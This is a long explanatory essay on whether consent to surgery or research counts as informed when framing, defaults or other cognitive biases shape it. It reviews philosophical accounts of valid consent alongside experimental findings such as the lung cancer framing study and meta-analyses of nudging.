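# Whether consent is informed when it is obtained by exploiting cognitive biases

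## What informed consent requires

A competent person gives informed consent when they agree, freely and with adequate information, to something another person would otherwise have no right to do. Doctors need it before they operate, and researchers need it before they enrol a volunteer in a trial. Philosophers apply much the same idea to sex and commerce. In the familiar cases where consent fails, the person learned too little or signed under a threat. A less obvious problem arises when people have every relevant fact but agree only because of how someone worded, ordered or timed them.

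Suppose a surgeon explains an operation to a patient, answers questions, and reports that 90% of patients survive it. The patient agrees, but would have refused if the surgeon had said that 10% of patients die. The surgeon has told no lie and withheld nothing, and the patient can subtract 90 from 100, yet the patient's consent depended on the wording. This is a choice reversal: a person consents under one description and would refuse under an equivalent one. Whether the patient was informed and whether the patient's consent gave the surgeon permission to operate are two separate questions that are easy to confuse.

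### What consent does

Consent changes what other people may do. Cutting into someone's abdomen is normally battery, but the patient's consent makes the same cut permissible surgery. The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd called this the moral "magic" of consent. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* (Millum and Bromwich, 2018) defines a person's act as valid consent to a treatment if and only if the person waives a right against that treatment by performing the act. The permission is usually narrow. A patient who lets a doctor draw blood has not agreed to a hug from that doctor, or to a needle from anybody else.

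Consent can be invalid even when the doctor who obtained it is not to blame. Suppose a doctor treats a sociable middle-aged man who, unknown to anyone, has early-onset Alzheimer's disease and cannot keep the relevant facts in mind long enough to decide. The doctor may reasonably take his agreement at face value, but his consent is still invalid. Similarly, a surgeon who quotes the survival figure out of habit may be blameless whether or not the patient's consent is valid.

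*Disclosure and Consent to Medical Research Participation* (Bromwich and Millum, 2013) sets out the conditions for valid consent that bioethicists generally accept. The person must have the capacity to decide (competence), receive the relevant information from whoever seeks consent (disclosure), grasp enough of what the act involves (understanding), and decide free of illegitimate control by others (voluntariness). The person must also express agreement through a word, signature or gesture. Severe dementia can leave a person without competence. If a physician refuses to treat a patient unless the patient joins a study, the patient's consent is not voluntary. Control comes in degrees, and a thief who threatens to kill a victim has more of it than one who threatens to tweak the victim's nose. Bromwich and Millum deliberately leave open how much control it takes to void consent, which matters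 a good deal for influences as mild as a choice of words.

Bioethicists often use "informed consent" to mean consent that is informed, voluntary and given by someone with decision-making capacity, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* does. On that usage, consent that fails for any reason is not informed consent, so the two questions about the surgical patient become one. A narrower usage keeps the questions separate. Consent is informed when it follows adequate disclosure and rests on adequate understanding, and it is valid when it succeeds in giving permission.

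The requirement is fairly recent. Hippocratic writers advised physicians to "conceal most things from the patient", and for centuries most patients trusted the doctor's decision. In 1947, after the trial of Nazi doctors who had experimented on prisoners, the judges at Nuremberg issued a code that made the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential" to research. Abuses continued, and in 1963 three researchers at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn injected live cancer cells into 22 chronically ill patients, after a physician had described the injection as a skin test for immunity. During the 1970s respect for autonomy, roughly a person's rule over his or her own life, became the leading justification for informed consent. Courts in the United States, England and Wales have also largely stopped relying on the medical profession's customs to decide what a doctor must tell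 a patient. The most influential philosophical account came from Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*. They held that people act autonomously when they act intentionally, with understanding, and free of controlling influence, and that valid consent must substantially meet these conditions. They also distinguished informed consent as an autonomous authorization from consent that merely takes effect under the rules of a court or hospital, so a signed form may be valid under a hospital's rules without being an autonomous authorization.

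### Disclosure and understanding

Doctors presumably disclose facts so that patients will understand them, so it seems that patients must understand whatever doctors must disclose. The main codes of research ethics take this view. The guidelines of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences list 26 items that a researcher must always provide, and make the researcher responsible for ensuring that the volunteer has adequately understood them.

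*Informed Consent* (Millum and Bromwich, 2021) cites a 2001 survey of American cancer patients enrolled in a range of trials. Of those surveyed, 29% wrongly agreed that researchers had already proven the trial treatment to be the best for their type of cancer, and another 40% were unsure. 64% did not recognise that being in a trial carried risks beyond those of standard treatment. If valid consent requires participants to understand all facts like these, a great deal of respectable research has gone ahead without it, yet hardly anyone has called for that research to stop. Millum and Bromwich think this reaction may be right, and that valid consent may not require so much understanding.

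Millum and Bromwich compare two imagined trials of a drug with four risks, A, B, C and D. In the first, the researcher knows only about A and B. She discloses both and adds that there may be unknown risks, and the volunteer understands and agrees. His consent looks valid. In the second, the researcher also knows about C but doesn't mention it. The volunteer hears the same words, understands just as much, and agrees, but now his consent looks invalid. Since his understanding is the same in both trials, it cannot explain the difference. Millum and Bromwich argue that control explains it, because by withholding C the researcher decides what he gets to consider. On this account, the main purpose of disclosure is to protect voluntariness by keeping the person asking for consent from taking over the decision. Good intentions do not excuse withholding information, as when the Brooklyn researchers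 kept the word "cancer" from their patients partly to spare them anxiety.

A researcher must disclose a fact if she knows it, has reason to think it relevant to the volunteer's decision, and judges that the volunteer would reasonably expect to hear it. To give valid consent, the volunteer needs to understand only that he is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what he is consenting to. He does not need to understand the risks. Bromwich and Millum illustrate this with Dawn, an asthmatic who signs up for a low-key study of asthma drugs. She reads a clear, simple consent form for two minutes, gets bored, and goes back to watching television. If the investigator gave her a fair opportunity to understand, her consent may be valid even if she has decided badly.

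That requirement can seem too thin for serious cases, and Millum and Bromwich partly concede this. In their example, Billy stares out of the window while a doctor explains a trial that will put a stimulation device in his brain. Billy may know enough to waive his rights, but researchers also have a duty to help people decide well. That duty grows with the stakes and can make it wrong to enrol him.

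When understanding and disclosure are treated separately, the surgical patient easily passes the short test of understanding, since the patient knows what the operation is and that signing permits it. The duty to disclose becomes more demanding, because the way information is presented can exert control even when the content is complete. A researcher who explains the risks in English to someone she knows speaks only Spanish has effectively disclosed nothing. Bromwich and Millum go further with the case of Dr Singh, who learns at a conference that patients commonly have a "therapeutic misconception", mistaking research procedures for treatment chosen for their own benefit, but carries on recruiting exactly as before. In their view, she now fails in her duty to disclose, because what she has learned gives her a new power over her patients' decisions. They say the same of well-known cognitive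 biases: an investigator who presents the facts without attending to them gives us reason to question the validity of the consent. A surgeon who knows how people respond to survival figures is in Dr Singh's position. However, a reason to question consent does not establish that it is void, and the argument does not identify a neutral way to state a 10% risk of death.

Dougherty (2020), in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, agrees that a failure to disclose can void consent but gives a different reason. On this view, a physician has a duty to help the patient reach a good enough position to decide, and cannot rely on consent that the patient gave because the physician breached that duty. In one of Dougherty's examples, the patient is missing no facts. A physician gives the patient a sedative for anxiety, knowing that it makes people think less clearly and worry less about risk,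 and these effects lead the patient to agree to an operation. Dougherty counts the consent as invalid because the physician has reduced the patient's capacity. Presenting a risk as a survival rate may also make it feel smaller, but it leaves the patient's faculties intact. Much of the disagreement about exploited biases is about how much that difference matters.

Dougherty also includes risks among the things a patient must understand. On this view, consent fails when the patient gives it because they are not in a good enough position to decide, even if the physician could not have improved that position. Millum and Bromwich would accept consent from someone who failed to grasp the risks after a careful and accessible explanation, but Dougherty sometimes would not.

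### Two purposes of consent

These disputes reflect two ideas of what consent is for. The first, which derives from Faden and Beauchamp, is that consent matters because it expresses an autonomous decision, so the quality of a person's thinking directly affects whether their consent is valid. The second is that consent matters because it gives people a fair chance to refuse. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon supplied the model for this second idea with a case in which officials dig up hazardous waste to move it, and a pedestrian is injured while taking a short cut across the site. To decide who is responsible, we need to know the pedestrian's state of mind and also whether the officials had good reason to dig, took precautions and publicised the danger.

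In *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent*, Miller and Wertheimer (2011) use this kind of fairness as the basis for a theory of consent to research. On their theory, how much a person must understand depends on what the person stands to lose. They compare two trials of treatments for depression. One randomly assigns people to either of two standard treatments with similar risks and benefits. Even after a clear explanation, some participants wrongly believe that a doctor will pick whichever treatment suits them best. Miller and Wertheimer would accept their consent, and they consider it disrespectful to turn them away from a trial that is unlikely to harm them. The other trial compares an experimental drug with a placebo. They hold that the same misunderstanding invalidates consent to this trial because it hides a real possible loss.

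Both ideas have difficult cases. PRIM&R's *Informed Consent, Fair Transaction, and Fond Remembrance*, a tribute to Wertheimer from a research ethics association, contains the objection that people entering a study should always know it is research, however low the risk. In *Two Models of Informed Consent*, Jansen (2022) imagines a willing volunteer who has had every opportunity to learn about a trial but does not want to. If a researcher who knows this should not enrol her, it is hard to explain why on the fair-chance view, because she had the opportunity to learn.

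Refusals are a problem for the autonomy view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a competent patient who refuses a safe, urgent and beneficial operation because of a simple factual mistake, with no time left to correct it. The refusal is hardly autonomous, yet doctors still may not restrain the patient and operate. So respect for autonomous decisions cannot be the only reason for requiring consent. The example also shows an asymmetry between consent and refusal. If the surgeon had quoted the 10% mortality figure and the patient had refused, the refusal would have bound the surgeon even though it depended on wording just as much as the actual consent did.

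The two purposes lead to different questions about the surgical case. If informed consent is meant to protect autonomous decisions, the question is whether the patient's agreement can express their values when another wording would have led them to refuse. For those concerned with fair chances, the focus is on the surgeon's conduct. Choosing the survival figure because it makes patients more likely to sign seems unfair, even though the patient had the number, could ask about it and could walk away.

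### Biases, heuristics and nudges

A cognitive bias is a systematic tendency to depart from a standard of good reasoning in judgment or choice, so identifying one requires stating the standard first. One example is unrealistic optimism, which Jansen and colleagues have studied among patients in early-phase cancer trials. A patient may accept that a trial helps very few participants and still expect to be one of them. If nothing sets this patient apart from the others, the expectation departs from the standard that similar patients have similar chances.

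A heuristic is a mental shortcut. For example, people often judge how common something is by how easily they can recall an instance. This works fairly well because common things tend to come to mind easily, but it misleads a patient into overestimating the risk of a very rare complication if a neighbour died of it last month. A bias is the pattern of error that a heuristic sometimes produces. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman drew this connection in a 1974 paper.

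A framing effect is a change in someone's choice caused by describing the same option in a different but supposedly equivalent way, as in the 90% survival case. It is debatable whether two descriptions that match arithmetically also give the listener the same information.

A default is the outcome that takes effect when a person does nothing. A hospital might, for example, test every incoming patient for HIV unless the patient explicitly objects. Defenders say patients still make the decision as long as opting out is easy. Critics answer that silence counts as consent only where a convention gives it that meaning, and that many patients will not know there is a test to object to.

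A nudge is an influence meant to change behaviour predictably without removing options or making them much costlier. A canteen manager who puts the fruit at eye level and the cakes on the bottom shelf is nudging. Setting a default can be a nudge, and so can choosing the survival figure to encourage surgery. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a subtler clinical example, in which a doctor begins and ends a prognosis with the hopeful news to make the whole sound more hopeful. It leaves open how such mild manipulation affects informed consent. Some nudges don't rely on a bias. A text message reminding someone of an appointment, for example, works by supplying a fact. A frame can also trigger a bias when nobody means to nudge, because the surgeon has to describe the risk in some way.

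### Where a bias can act

A bias may distort what a person believes. Suppose the surgical patient hears "90% survive", takes the operation to be practically safe, and would put the chance of dying at one in a hundred. The actual chance is one in ten, so the patient is wrong about the thing that matters most. This patient is not adequately informed, unless one accepts Millum and Bromwich's view that a patient need not understand the risks.

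A bias can also distort how a patient weighs true beliefs. A patient may know that ten in a hundred people die, yet give those deaths less weight because the odds were described with the word "survive". The usual conditions for consent don't obviously cover this. Jansen once classed such biases as internal obstacles to voluntariness, but later accepted the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum's view that medical ethics has always understood voluntariness in terms of outside pressure. Jansen now proposes adding a condition called appreciation to the standard list, in addition to capacity. Under this proposal, biased patients keep their capacity to consent, but their bias can still compromise the validity of their consent. The new condition would be demanding, because biases are common in everyday thinking.

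A bias may also affect who controls the decision. Suppose two surgeons each tell the same patient that 90% of people survive an operation. One says it out of habit, while the other says it to secure a signature, knowing that this patient would balk at the mortality figure. The patient's beliefs and weighing could be identical in both cases, so if only the second consent is defective, the defect must lie in the surgeon's control over the choice. *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?* describes illegitimate control as pressure that deprives people of a fair opportunity to choose freely. It is unclear whether a well-chosen percentage exerts that kind of pressure. Manipulation can void consent, as deception can, but philosophers disagree about when it does.

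Of these three effects, only the distortion of belief clearly leaves a patient uninformed. A patient who knows the odds and what signing permits is informed in the ordinary sense, even if a bias has skewed how they weigh what they know or someone has used it to steer their choice. Their consent may still be invalid. A fully briefed patient who signs under threat is also informed, but nobody thinks the signature gives permission.

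## How far biases change what people agree to

Psychologists usually test the effect of wording by giving separate groups of people the same facts in different words. If the groups are otherwise alike, any large difference in what they choose must come from the wording.

### Framing

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, gave students in the United States and Canada a classroom questionnaire about a disease that was likely to kill 600 people. They asked 152 students to choose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72% chose to save 200 for certain. Another 155 students chose between the same programmes, described in terms of deaths. Under one, 400 people would die, and under the other there was a one-in-three chance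 that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. Of this group, 22% chose the certain outcome.

Tversky and Kahneman explained the shift with prospect theory, their account of how people choose under risk. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further gain or loss matters less than the one before. A gamble that yields x with probability p, and otherwise changes nothing, is worth π(p)v(x), where v(x) is the value a person places on x and π(p) is the weight they give to its probability. Saving 600 lives feels less than three times as good as saving 200, so a one-in-three chance of saving 600 seems worse than saving 200 for certain. But losing 600 lives feels less than one and a half times as bad as losing 400, so a two-in-three chance of losing 600 seems better than losing 400 for certain. This explanation assumes that both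 versions convey the same facts, an assumption that later experiments by the psychologist David Mandel call into question.

Gelinas notes in *Frames, Choice-Reversal, and Consent* (2015) that researchers have replicated such studies dozens of times. One of the larger replications, *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein et al., 2014), gave the disease problem to more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found the same shift at roughly half its original size.

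The disease problem is about policy for strangers, so nobody in it consents to anything. McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, came closer to the surgical patient's situation. They asked 1,153 people to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation therapy. The participants were 238 men with other chronic conditions, 424 radiologists, and 491 business students who had taken courses in statistics and decision theory. The choice involved a real trade-off:

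| Out of 100 patients | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| Alive after treatment | 90 | 100 |
| Alive after one year | 68 | 77 |
| Alive after five years | 34 | 22 |

Some participants read these figures as numbers of survivors and others as numbers of deaths. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) gives the results for participants who knew which treatment was which. Of the 247 people who read survival figures, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% of the 336 who read mortality figures. (The figures of 25% and 42% that are also cited probably average over more of the study's conditions.) Tversky and Kahneman suggest that cutting the immediate risk of death from 10% to zero looks like a bigger improvement than raising survival from 90% to 100%.

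The two experiments show that positive wording does not always steer people towards the safer option. Describing outcomes as lives saved drew people towards the safe option in the disease problem, but describing them in terms of survival drew people towards the operation that might kill them at once. Someone who wants a particular answer therefore has to know how a frame works in that specific case.

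McNeil and colleagues expected the radiologists and students to resist the wording better than the patients, but the effect was no smaller in either group than in the patients, according to the translation of their study in *La dimensione cognitiva dell'errore in medicina* (2006), edited by Crupi, Gensini and Motterlini. *Human decision-making in medicine*, a Purdue University doctoral dissertation, provides some contrary evidence. In its version of the lung cancer choice, which combined survival rates with life expectancy, students showed a framing effect and physicians did not. Medical experience may help people resist framing, but patients can't count on their doctors to be immune.

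Some of the effect in the lung cancer study may come from readers misunderstanding the numbers. The mortality version listed 10 deaths from surgery during treatment, 32 by the end of one year and 66 by the end of five, with each number including the ones before it. Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, suspected that readers were adding the three together and getting 108 deaths among 100 patients. They repeated the experiment with 150 students in Milan, and 81.3% of those who read survival figures chose surgery, compared with 20.0% of those who read mortality figures. In a second experiment, they rewrote the mortality version to list only the new deaths in each period, which were 10, 22 and 34. The gap almost vanished, with 73.3% choosing surgery in the survival version and 71.1% in the mortality version.

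A third experiment used only mortality figures. In the original format, 51.8% of readers said that the numbers were wrong. Of the 117 people who chose radiation in that format, 45.3% gave its long-term results as their reason, although surgery has better long-term results. Many of these people seem to have had the facts wrong, so if the choice had been real, their consent would have been uninformed on any view that requires a patient to understand the risks.

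Misreading probably isn't the whole explanation, though. Woodhead (2006), in *Debiasing the framing effect in younger and older adults' medical decision making*, tested 63 younger adults and 61 people aged 65 or over. One scenario listed the deaths in each period separately, so adding them gave the right total. Even so, among younger adults in the control group, 81.3% chose surgery in the survival version and 43.8% in the mortality version. In the older control group, the figures were 71.4% and 28.6%.

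Doctors can also make a benefit look larger by choosing which number to report. One study that Crupi and colleagues reprint uses a trial of drugs for high blood pressure. A doctor could report that the drugs cut deaths over five years from 7.8% to 6.3%, or that they cut the death rate by 20.3%. I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit; doctors just as prone as patients* (2011) describes research in which relative reductions made treatments seem most beneficial and absolute survival rates made them seem least beneficial. This is a weaker example of a framing effect than the survival and mortality figures, because the relative figure leaves out how common death was to begin with. Telling a patient only "20.3%" is therefore a failure of ordinary disclosure.

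A promise of certainty can also make an option more attractive. Tversky and Kahneman describe an unpublished study of a hypothetical vaccine that halves a 20% risk of disease. People found the vaccine more attractive when it was presented as giving full protection against one of two equally likely strains than when it was presented as working in half of all cases.

### Defaults and the order of events

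Unlike a frame, a default also affects people who never think about the choice. Johnson and Goldstein (2003), in *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed. When they had to opt out, 82% stayed in, and when they had to choose without a default, 79% agreed.

Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries. About 12% of Germans had signed up as donors under an opt-in system, while 99.98% of Austrians counted as consenting because the law presumed consent unless they objected. The Austrian figure therefore mostly measures how few people objected. The effect on donation itself was far smaller, with presumed consent raising the rate of actual donation by an estimated 16% or so. Deceptive Design's *Exploiting vulnerabilities in decision-making* gives one reason, drawn from follow-up work by the economist Richard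 Thaler. Hospital staff typically ask the family before taking organs, and the presumption of consent is often set aside because nobody has a record of what the dead person chose.

People may stay with a default because they don't notice that they can change it, lack the time or energy to do so, or take it as a recommendation from whoever set it. Deceptive Design also describes a test by Chile's consumer protection agency, which showed different cookie consent screens to more than 70,000 people. Switching tracking off by default raised the share who rejected cookies by 86 percentage points. Most people probably care little about a single cookie screen, so such a large shift is better evidence of inattention than of changed minds.

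Indifference is a less plausible explanation when patients are deciding how they want to die. Halpern and colleagues (2013), in *Default Options in Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals for End-of-Life Care*, randomly assigned 132 seriously ill patients to one of three versions of an advance directive, a document that records the care a person wants if they become unable to speak for themselves. When the form had nothing ticked, 61% of patients chose care aimed at comfort. When the researchers had already ticked comfort, 77% kept that choice. When they had ticked care aimed at prolonging life, 43% switched to comfort.

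The researchers then told patients about the defaults and let them revise their answers, but almost none did. The patients may have endorsed their choices on reflection, been unwilling to reopen a painful question, or come to see the answers as their own once they had given them. The trial cannot separate these explanations, but it suggests that revealing a default afterwards does little to undo its effect.

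The order in which people get information can also affect what they agree to. Crupi and colleagues cite a study by Redelmeier, Shafir and Aujla in which nurses said whether they would donate an organ. One group learned at the outset that they were compatible donors, and 44% agreed to donate. The other group could first ask for a compatibility test, and 65% ended up agreeing. Of the 59 nurses who asked for the test and learned that they were compatible, 55 agreed. Redelmeier and colleagues think that when people have looked for a piece of information, they infer that it must be important. If so, a recruiter could get more people to agree by having them take a small preliminary step, without changing what they eventually learn.

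### How large the effects are

Famous experiments are a poor guide to the usual size of an effect, because striking results are more likely to be published. In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens and colleagues (2022) combined more than 200 studies covering about two million participants and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which is small to medium by the usual conventions. They also found signs that studies with weak or null results were missing from the literature.

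*No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier et al., 2022) reanalysed the same data, using statistical models to estimate what the average effect would be if journals had published the missing studies. The estimate fell to 0.04, with a plausible range from zero to 0.14. Results varied so much between studies that some nudges may still work well while others do nothing. The average also combines reminders, labels and defaults, so it is a poor guide to the effect of any one of them. Still, it isn't safe to assume that an arbitrary change of wording will have much effect on what people choose.

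*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) used the full records of two American "nudge units", teams that test behavioural interventions for government agencies, so its results did not depend on which trials researchers chose to publish. Across 126 trials covering 23 million people, the average nudge raised the rate of the desired behaviour by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals.

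Deceptive Design describes a British trial in which changing a web page had a modest effect on how many people joined the organ donor register. The government tested eight versions of the page, which invited people who had just renewed their vehicle tax to register, with more than a million visitors in all. On the plain page 2.3% registered, compared with 3.2% on the most successful version, which asked visitors whether they would accept a transplant if they needed one.

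These averages don't invalidate the results for particular cases. The lung cancer figures come from a hard choice between close alternatives, where a small influence can change the decision, and patients in the advance directive trial may not have decided beforehand. Someone with a firm view about an easy choice is presumably much harder to sway. Consent to serious treatment is often more like the lung cancer choice, although the high stakes may lead people to think longer than they would about a questionnaire.

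### Whether debiasing works

Some philosophers argue that debiasing can restore the validity of a patient's consent, but this would help only if doctors can do it. McNeil and colleagues suggested that being aware of biases could help physicians and patients reduce them. The bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby doubts that teaching people about biases removes them.

The evidence on plain warnings supports Blumenthal-Barby. Woodhead reviews a 1977 experiment by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff on hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how well we would have predicted an answer we already know. Fischhoff explained the bias to one group and asked them to avoid it, but they still showed it, as did a group that got no warning. Crupi and his fellow editors compare such errors to optical illusions, which do not go away when we look harder. The comparison is a little too pessimistic, since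 some methods that go beyond a warning have had an effect.

Asking people to give reasons before they choose can reduce the framing effect. In a 1991 study that Woodhead describes, Miller and Fagley gave participants problems like the disease problem and asked half of them for a rationale before they decided. The framing effect appeared only among those who gave no rationale. Sieck and Yates got a similar result in 1997 when participants wrote about why their choice was sensible before making it. Expecting to write about the choice afterwards did not help, and neither procedure removed the effect in a second problem, about a scholarship.

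Showing people both frames has had mixed results as a remedy. Bernstein, Chapman and Elstein reduced a framing effect in a clinical scenario by presenting the same drug outcomes in two forms before asking for a decision. McKee gave younger and older adults both the survival and mortality versions of the lung cancer choice, and many still chose differently depending on the version. A physician's recommendation did not eliminate the effect either.

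Some evidence suggests that framing may affect patients less if they first complete a questionnaire listing the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment. A 2004 study by Mashat found no significant framing effect among students who did this. Woodhead tried the same method with both age groups, while control participants answered unrelated questions about topics such as stress and dental hygiene. Among younger adults in the control group who saw the cumulative figures, 68.8% chose surgery when the figures described survival and 31.3% when they described mortality. Among those who had listed pros and cons, the percentages were 53.3% and 31.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

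That is weak evidence of success, because only 31 younger adults completed the questionnaire and a gap of 22 percentage points remained between the two versions. The study was too small to show whether the questionnaire had narrowed the gap at all. The results were worse for older adults, since those who listed pros and cons showed a framing effect with the cumulative figures and the older control group did not. This may be due to chance, as the groups were small, but it gives hospitals little reason to rely on such a form.

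Researchers have had more success changing the information than trying to change how people read it. Macchi and Zulato removed the effect by writing numbers that people could add correctly. The study in I.M. Matters found that people decided most accurately when they saw absolute survival, absolute mortality and the relative reduction together. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 students to make two choices between gambles for money, and 73% picked a pair that was worse overall than another available pair. When they combined each pair into a single gamble for a different group of 86 students, all of them chose the better one.

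In the gambling problem, however, one answer is plainly better once people see the problem clearly. Tversky and Kahneman concede that in the disease problem it isn't obvious which of the conflicting preferences a person should give up. The lung cancer choice seems similar. A patient who sees both the 90% and the 10% may notice that they lead her toward different choices and still have no way to decide between those choices.

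### From groups to individual patients

Most of these experiments compare separate groups, so they show how often people would reverse their choice but not which people would. In the lung cancer study, 82% of people who read survival figures chose surgery, compared with 56% of those who read mortality figures. If the groups were alike, at least 26 people in every 100 would choose surgery under the survival figures and radiation under the mortality figures. The number could be as high as 44 if some others would switch in the opposite direction.

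Among people who accept surgery after hearing survival figures, between about a third and just over half would have chosen radiation if they had heard mortality figures instead. A surgeon cannot tell from these numbers whether a particular patient is one of them.

By the same reasoning, a small average effect can still matter for consent. The British web page raised registrations by less than one percentage point, but hardly anyone registered to begin with. At least 28% of the people who signed up after seeing the successful message would not have done so had they seen the plain page. Some of them may have found the message a good reason to register, so the figure measures the page's influence, not how many people a bias misled.

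Researchers can look for individual reversals by giving the same person both versions, as McKee did. But people may remember their earlier answer and try to be consistent, which hides some reversals. Others may answer differently because they are unsure, and would have done so even if they had read the same version twice. A patient may also have no settled preference. The psychologist Frisch argues that framing effects cast doubt on the assumption that people have well-defined preferences, and Halpern and colleagues drew a similar lesson from their seriously ill patients.

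Before an operation, a doctor can give a real patient both descriptions and ask again. The answer would show what the patient wants after hearing both, but not what the patient would have said after hearing only the other description.

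## Whether a person swayed by a bias is still informed

The surgical patient who hears only that 90% of patients survive does not seem to have missed anything. If the consent is still uninformed, there must be something the patient does not know or has not understood.

### Whether equivalent descriptions carry the same facts

Director (2024), in *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent*, argues that framing does not deprive a person of information. By definition, a framing effect involves two logically equivalent descriptions that differ only in emphasis. Neither contains a fact the other lacks, so a doctor who picks one withholds nothing about the treatment and deceives nobody.

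This argument works only if the descriptions doctors use are equivalent. "90 out of 100 survive" implies 10 deaths only if "90" means exactly 90, but in ordinary speech a number often means "at least" that many. For example, when a job advertisement requires two years' experience, someone with five years can apply.

David Mandel tested how people read the numbers in the disease problem, where a programme is described either as saving 200 of 600 people or as letting 400 die. Yeo uses the results to build a case against framing in the paper *Framing effects from misleading implicatures*. In Mandel's experiment with 147 people, 64% said they had read an outcome number as "at least" that many, and 30% as "exactly" that many. On the "at least" reading, the two descriptions are not equivalent. If at least 200 people are saved, everyone might live, whereas if at least 400 die, everyone might die,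 so it is reasonable to like the programme more under the first description.

Mandel also gave 228 people the problem with "at least" or "exactly" added to the numbers. According to Yeo, 67.7% chose inconsistently across the two descriptions with "at least", and 73.3% chose consistently with "exactly". The setting also affects how people read the numbers. In a smaller experiment that attributed the choice to scarce medical resources, most people took the number of survivors as a maximum.

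If patients read surgical figures as minimums, they misjudge the risk. In the most extreme version that Yeo considers, a patient who hears "10 out of 100 die" treats every number of deaths from 10 to 100 as equally likely, and so expects 55 on average. A patient who interprets "90 out of 100 survive" the same way expects 95 survivors on average, and so only 5 deaths. Real patients presumably stay closer to the stated number, but the death figure would still make the operation seem more dangerous than it is, and the survival figure would make it seem safer.

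Yeo concludes that this kind of framing is presumptively wrong, because doctors owe patients precise survival and mortality rates. A doctor who says "at least 10 die" when exactly 10 do has said nothing false, but has left many patients with the wrong range in mind. Yeo also rejects Director's appeal to the definition of framing. We should judge the act of mentioning one half of an outcome and leaving out the other, and if that act misleads people, it does so however framing is defined.

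The evidence for Mandel's explanation is weaker than these percentages suggest. Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson report the underlying choices in *Exactly* (2013). With the original wording, 58% of Mandel's participants chose the certain option when it was described as saving lives and 26% when it was described as costing lives. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%. The gap halved, but with about 38 people in each group, a change of that size could easily be due to chance. Simmons and Nelson repeated the experiment with about 98 people in each group and found a strong framing effect even with "exactly". Their colleague Uri Simonsohn ran the problem with "exactly" in his classes over two years, and 63% of students chose the certain option in one version and 25% in the other.

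Yeo acknowledges these results and the further objection that people who have already chosen may report in the survey whichever reading makes their choice look sensible. Yeo replies that a reasonable suspicion is enough, because the doctor only has to add a word or two, either saying "exactly 10 die" or giving both numbers. Director objects that patients would then be swayed by which number comes first, but Yeo cites a study that found no such effect.

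This is a good reason for doctors to be more precise, but much weaker evidence that a particular patient who heard only "90% survive" had the wrong number in mind. If the framing effect persists when the wording includes "exactly", most of it is probably caused by something other than people misunderstanding the number.

### What a choice of words tells the listener

A listener can learn different things from two descriptions even when both give exact numbers. *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames* (Sher and McKenzie, 2006) calls two descriptions "information equivalent" only if the listener can infer nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them. Logically equivalent descriptions often fail this test because speakers do not choose their words at random.

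McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, review experiments on framing. People are more likely to call a cup "half empty" if it used to be full. In one experiment, participants poured half the water from a full cup into an empty one and then had to place "a half-empty cup" at the edge of the table. They tended to choose the cup that had started full. Speakers are also more likely to describe a research team by its successes if the team is strong. Listeners pick up on these habits. Those who read that a new treatment had a 50% survival rate, rather than a 50% mortality rate, were more likely to infer that the old treatment was worse.

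Inferences like these can produce a framing effect by themselves. In *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*, Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017) told people that a basketball player had either made 40% of his shots or missed 60%. People who read "made" thought the player more valuable. In a second group, people who read "made" guessed that typical players scored less often than people who read "missed" did. A third group saw the full record, 40% made and 60% missed, along with a guess from someone in the second group. They rated the player as more valuable when the guess came from someone who had read "made", although they had all seen the same record. In another experiment, the wording had much less effect on people who knew a lot about basketball, presumably because they already knew what was typical. The same people were as susceptible as everyone else to the framing of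 a medical treatment.

A patient who hears "90% survive" may conclude that this is a good rate for such an operation, or that the surgeon favours operating. If those conclusions are true, the wording has helped. *Nudging as informing* (Hurshman, 2025) defends some nudges on similar grounds, since patients rely on doctors to direct their attention to what matters. But a surgeon who quotes the survival figure because it gets patients to sign would quote it even if the rate were poor. Suppose other hospitals lose only 2% of patients in the same operation. A patient who infers from the surgeon's true statement that 90% is a good rate then has a false belief about the risk.

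Listeners can learn to be more careful. Leong (2018) found that listeners stopped drawing different conclusions from different frames when they were competing with the speaker. A car buyer has an obvious reason to be on guard, but most patients assume that their surgeon is on their side, so they are probably more susceptible to framing.

Skill with language does not protect people from being swayed either. In an experiment reported in *How syntax promotes stereotypes* (Holmes, Wu and colleagues, 2026), some people read that girls do just as well as boys at maths, and others read that boys do just as well as girls. The first wording implies that boys set the standard. People who were better at spotting such implications were more likely to conclude that the group setting the standard had more natural ability, even though the report they read described the two groups as equal.

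McKenzie and colleagues say that nobody has established this explanation for choices like the disease problem, where both options come in the same wording. The lung cancer study had a similar design, since participants saw figures for surgery and radiation side by side. They had less need to guess how the two compared, yet the wording still affected their choices.

### Whether understanding includes the right amount of fear

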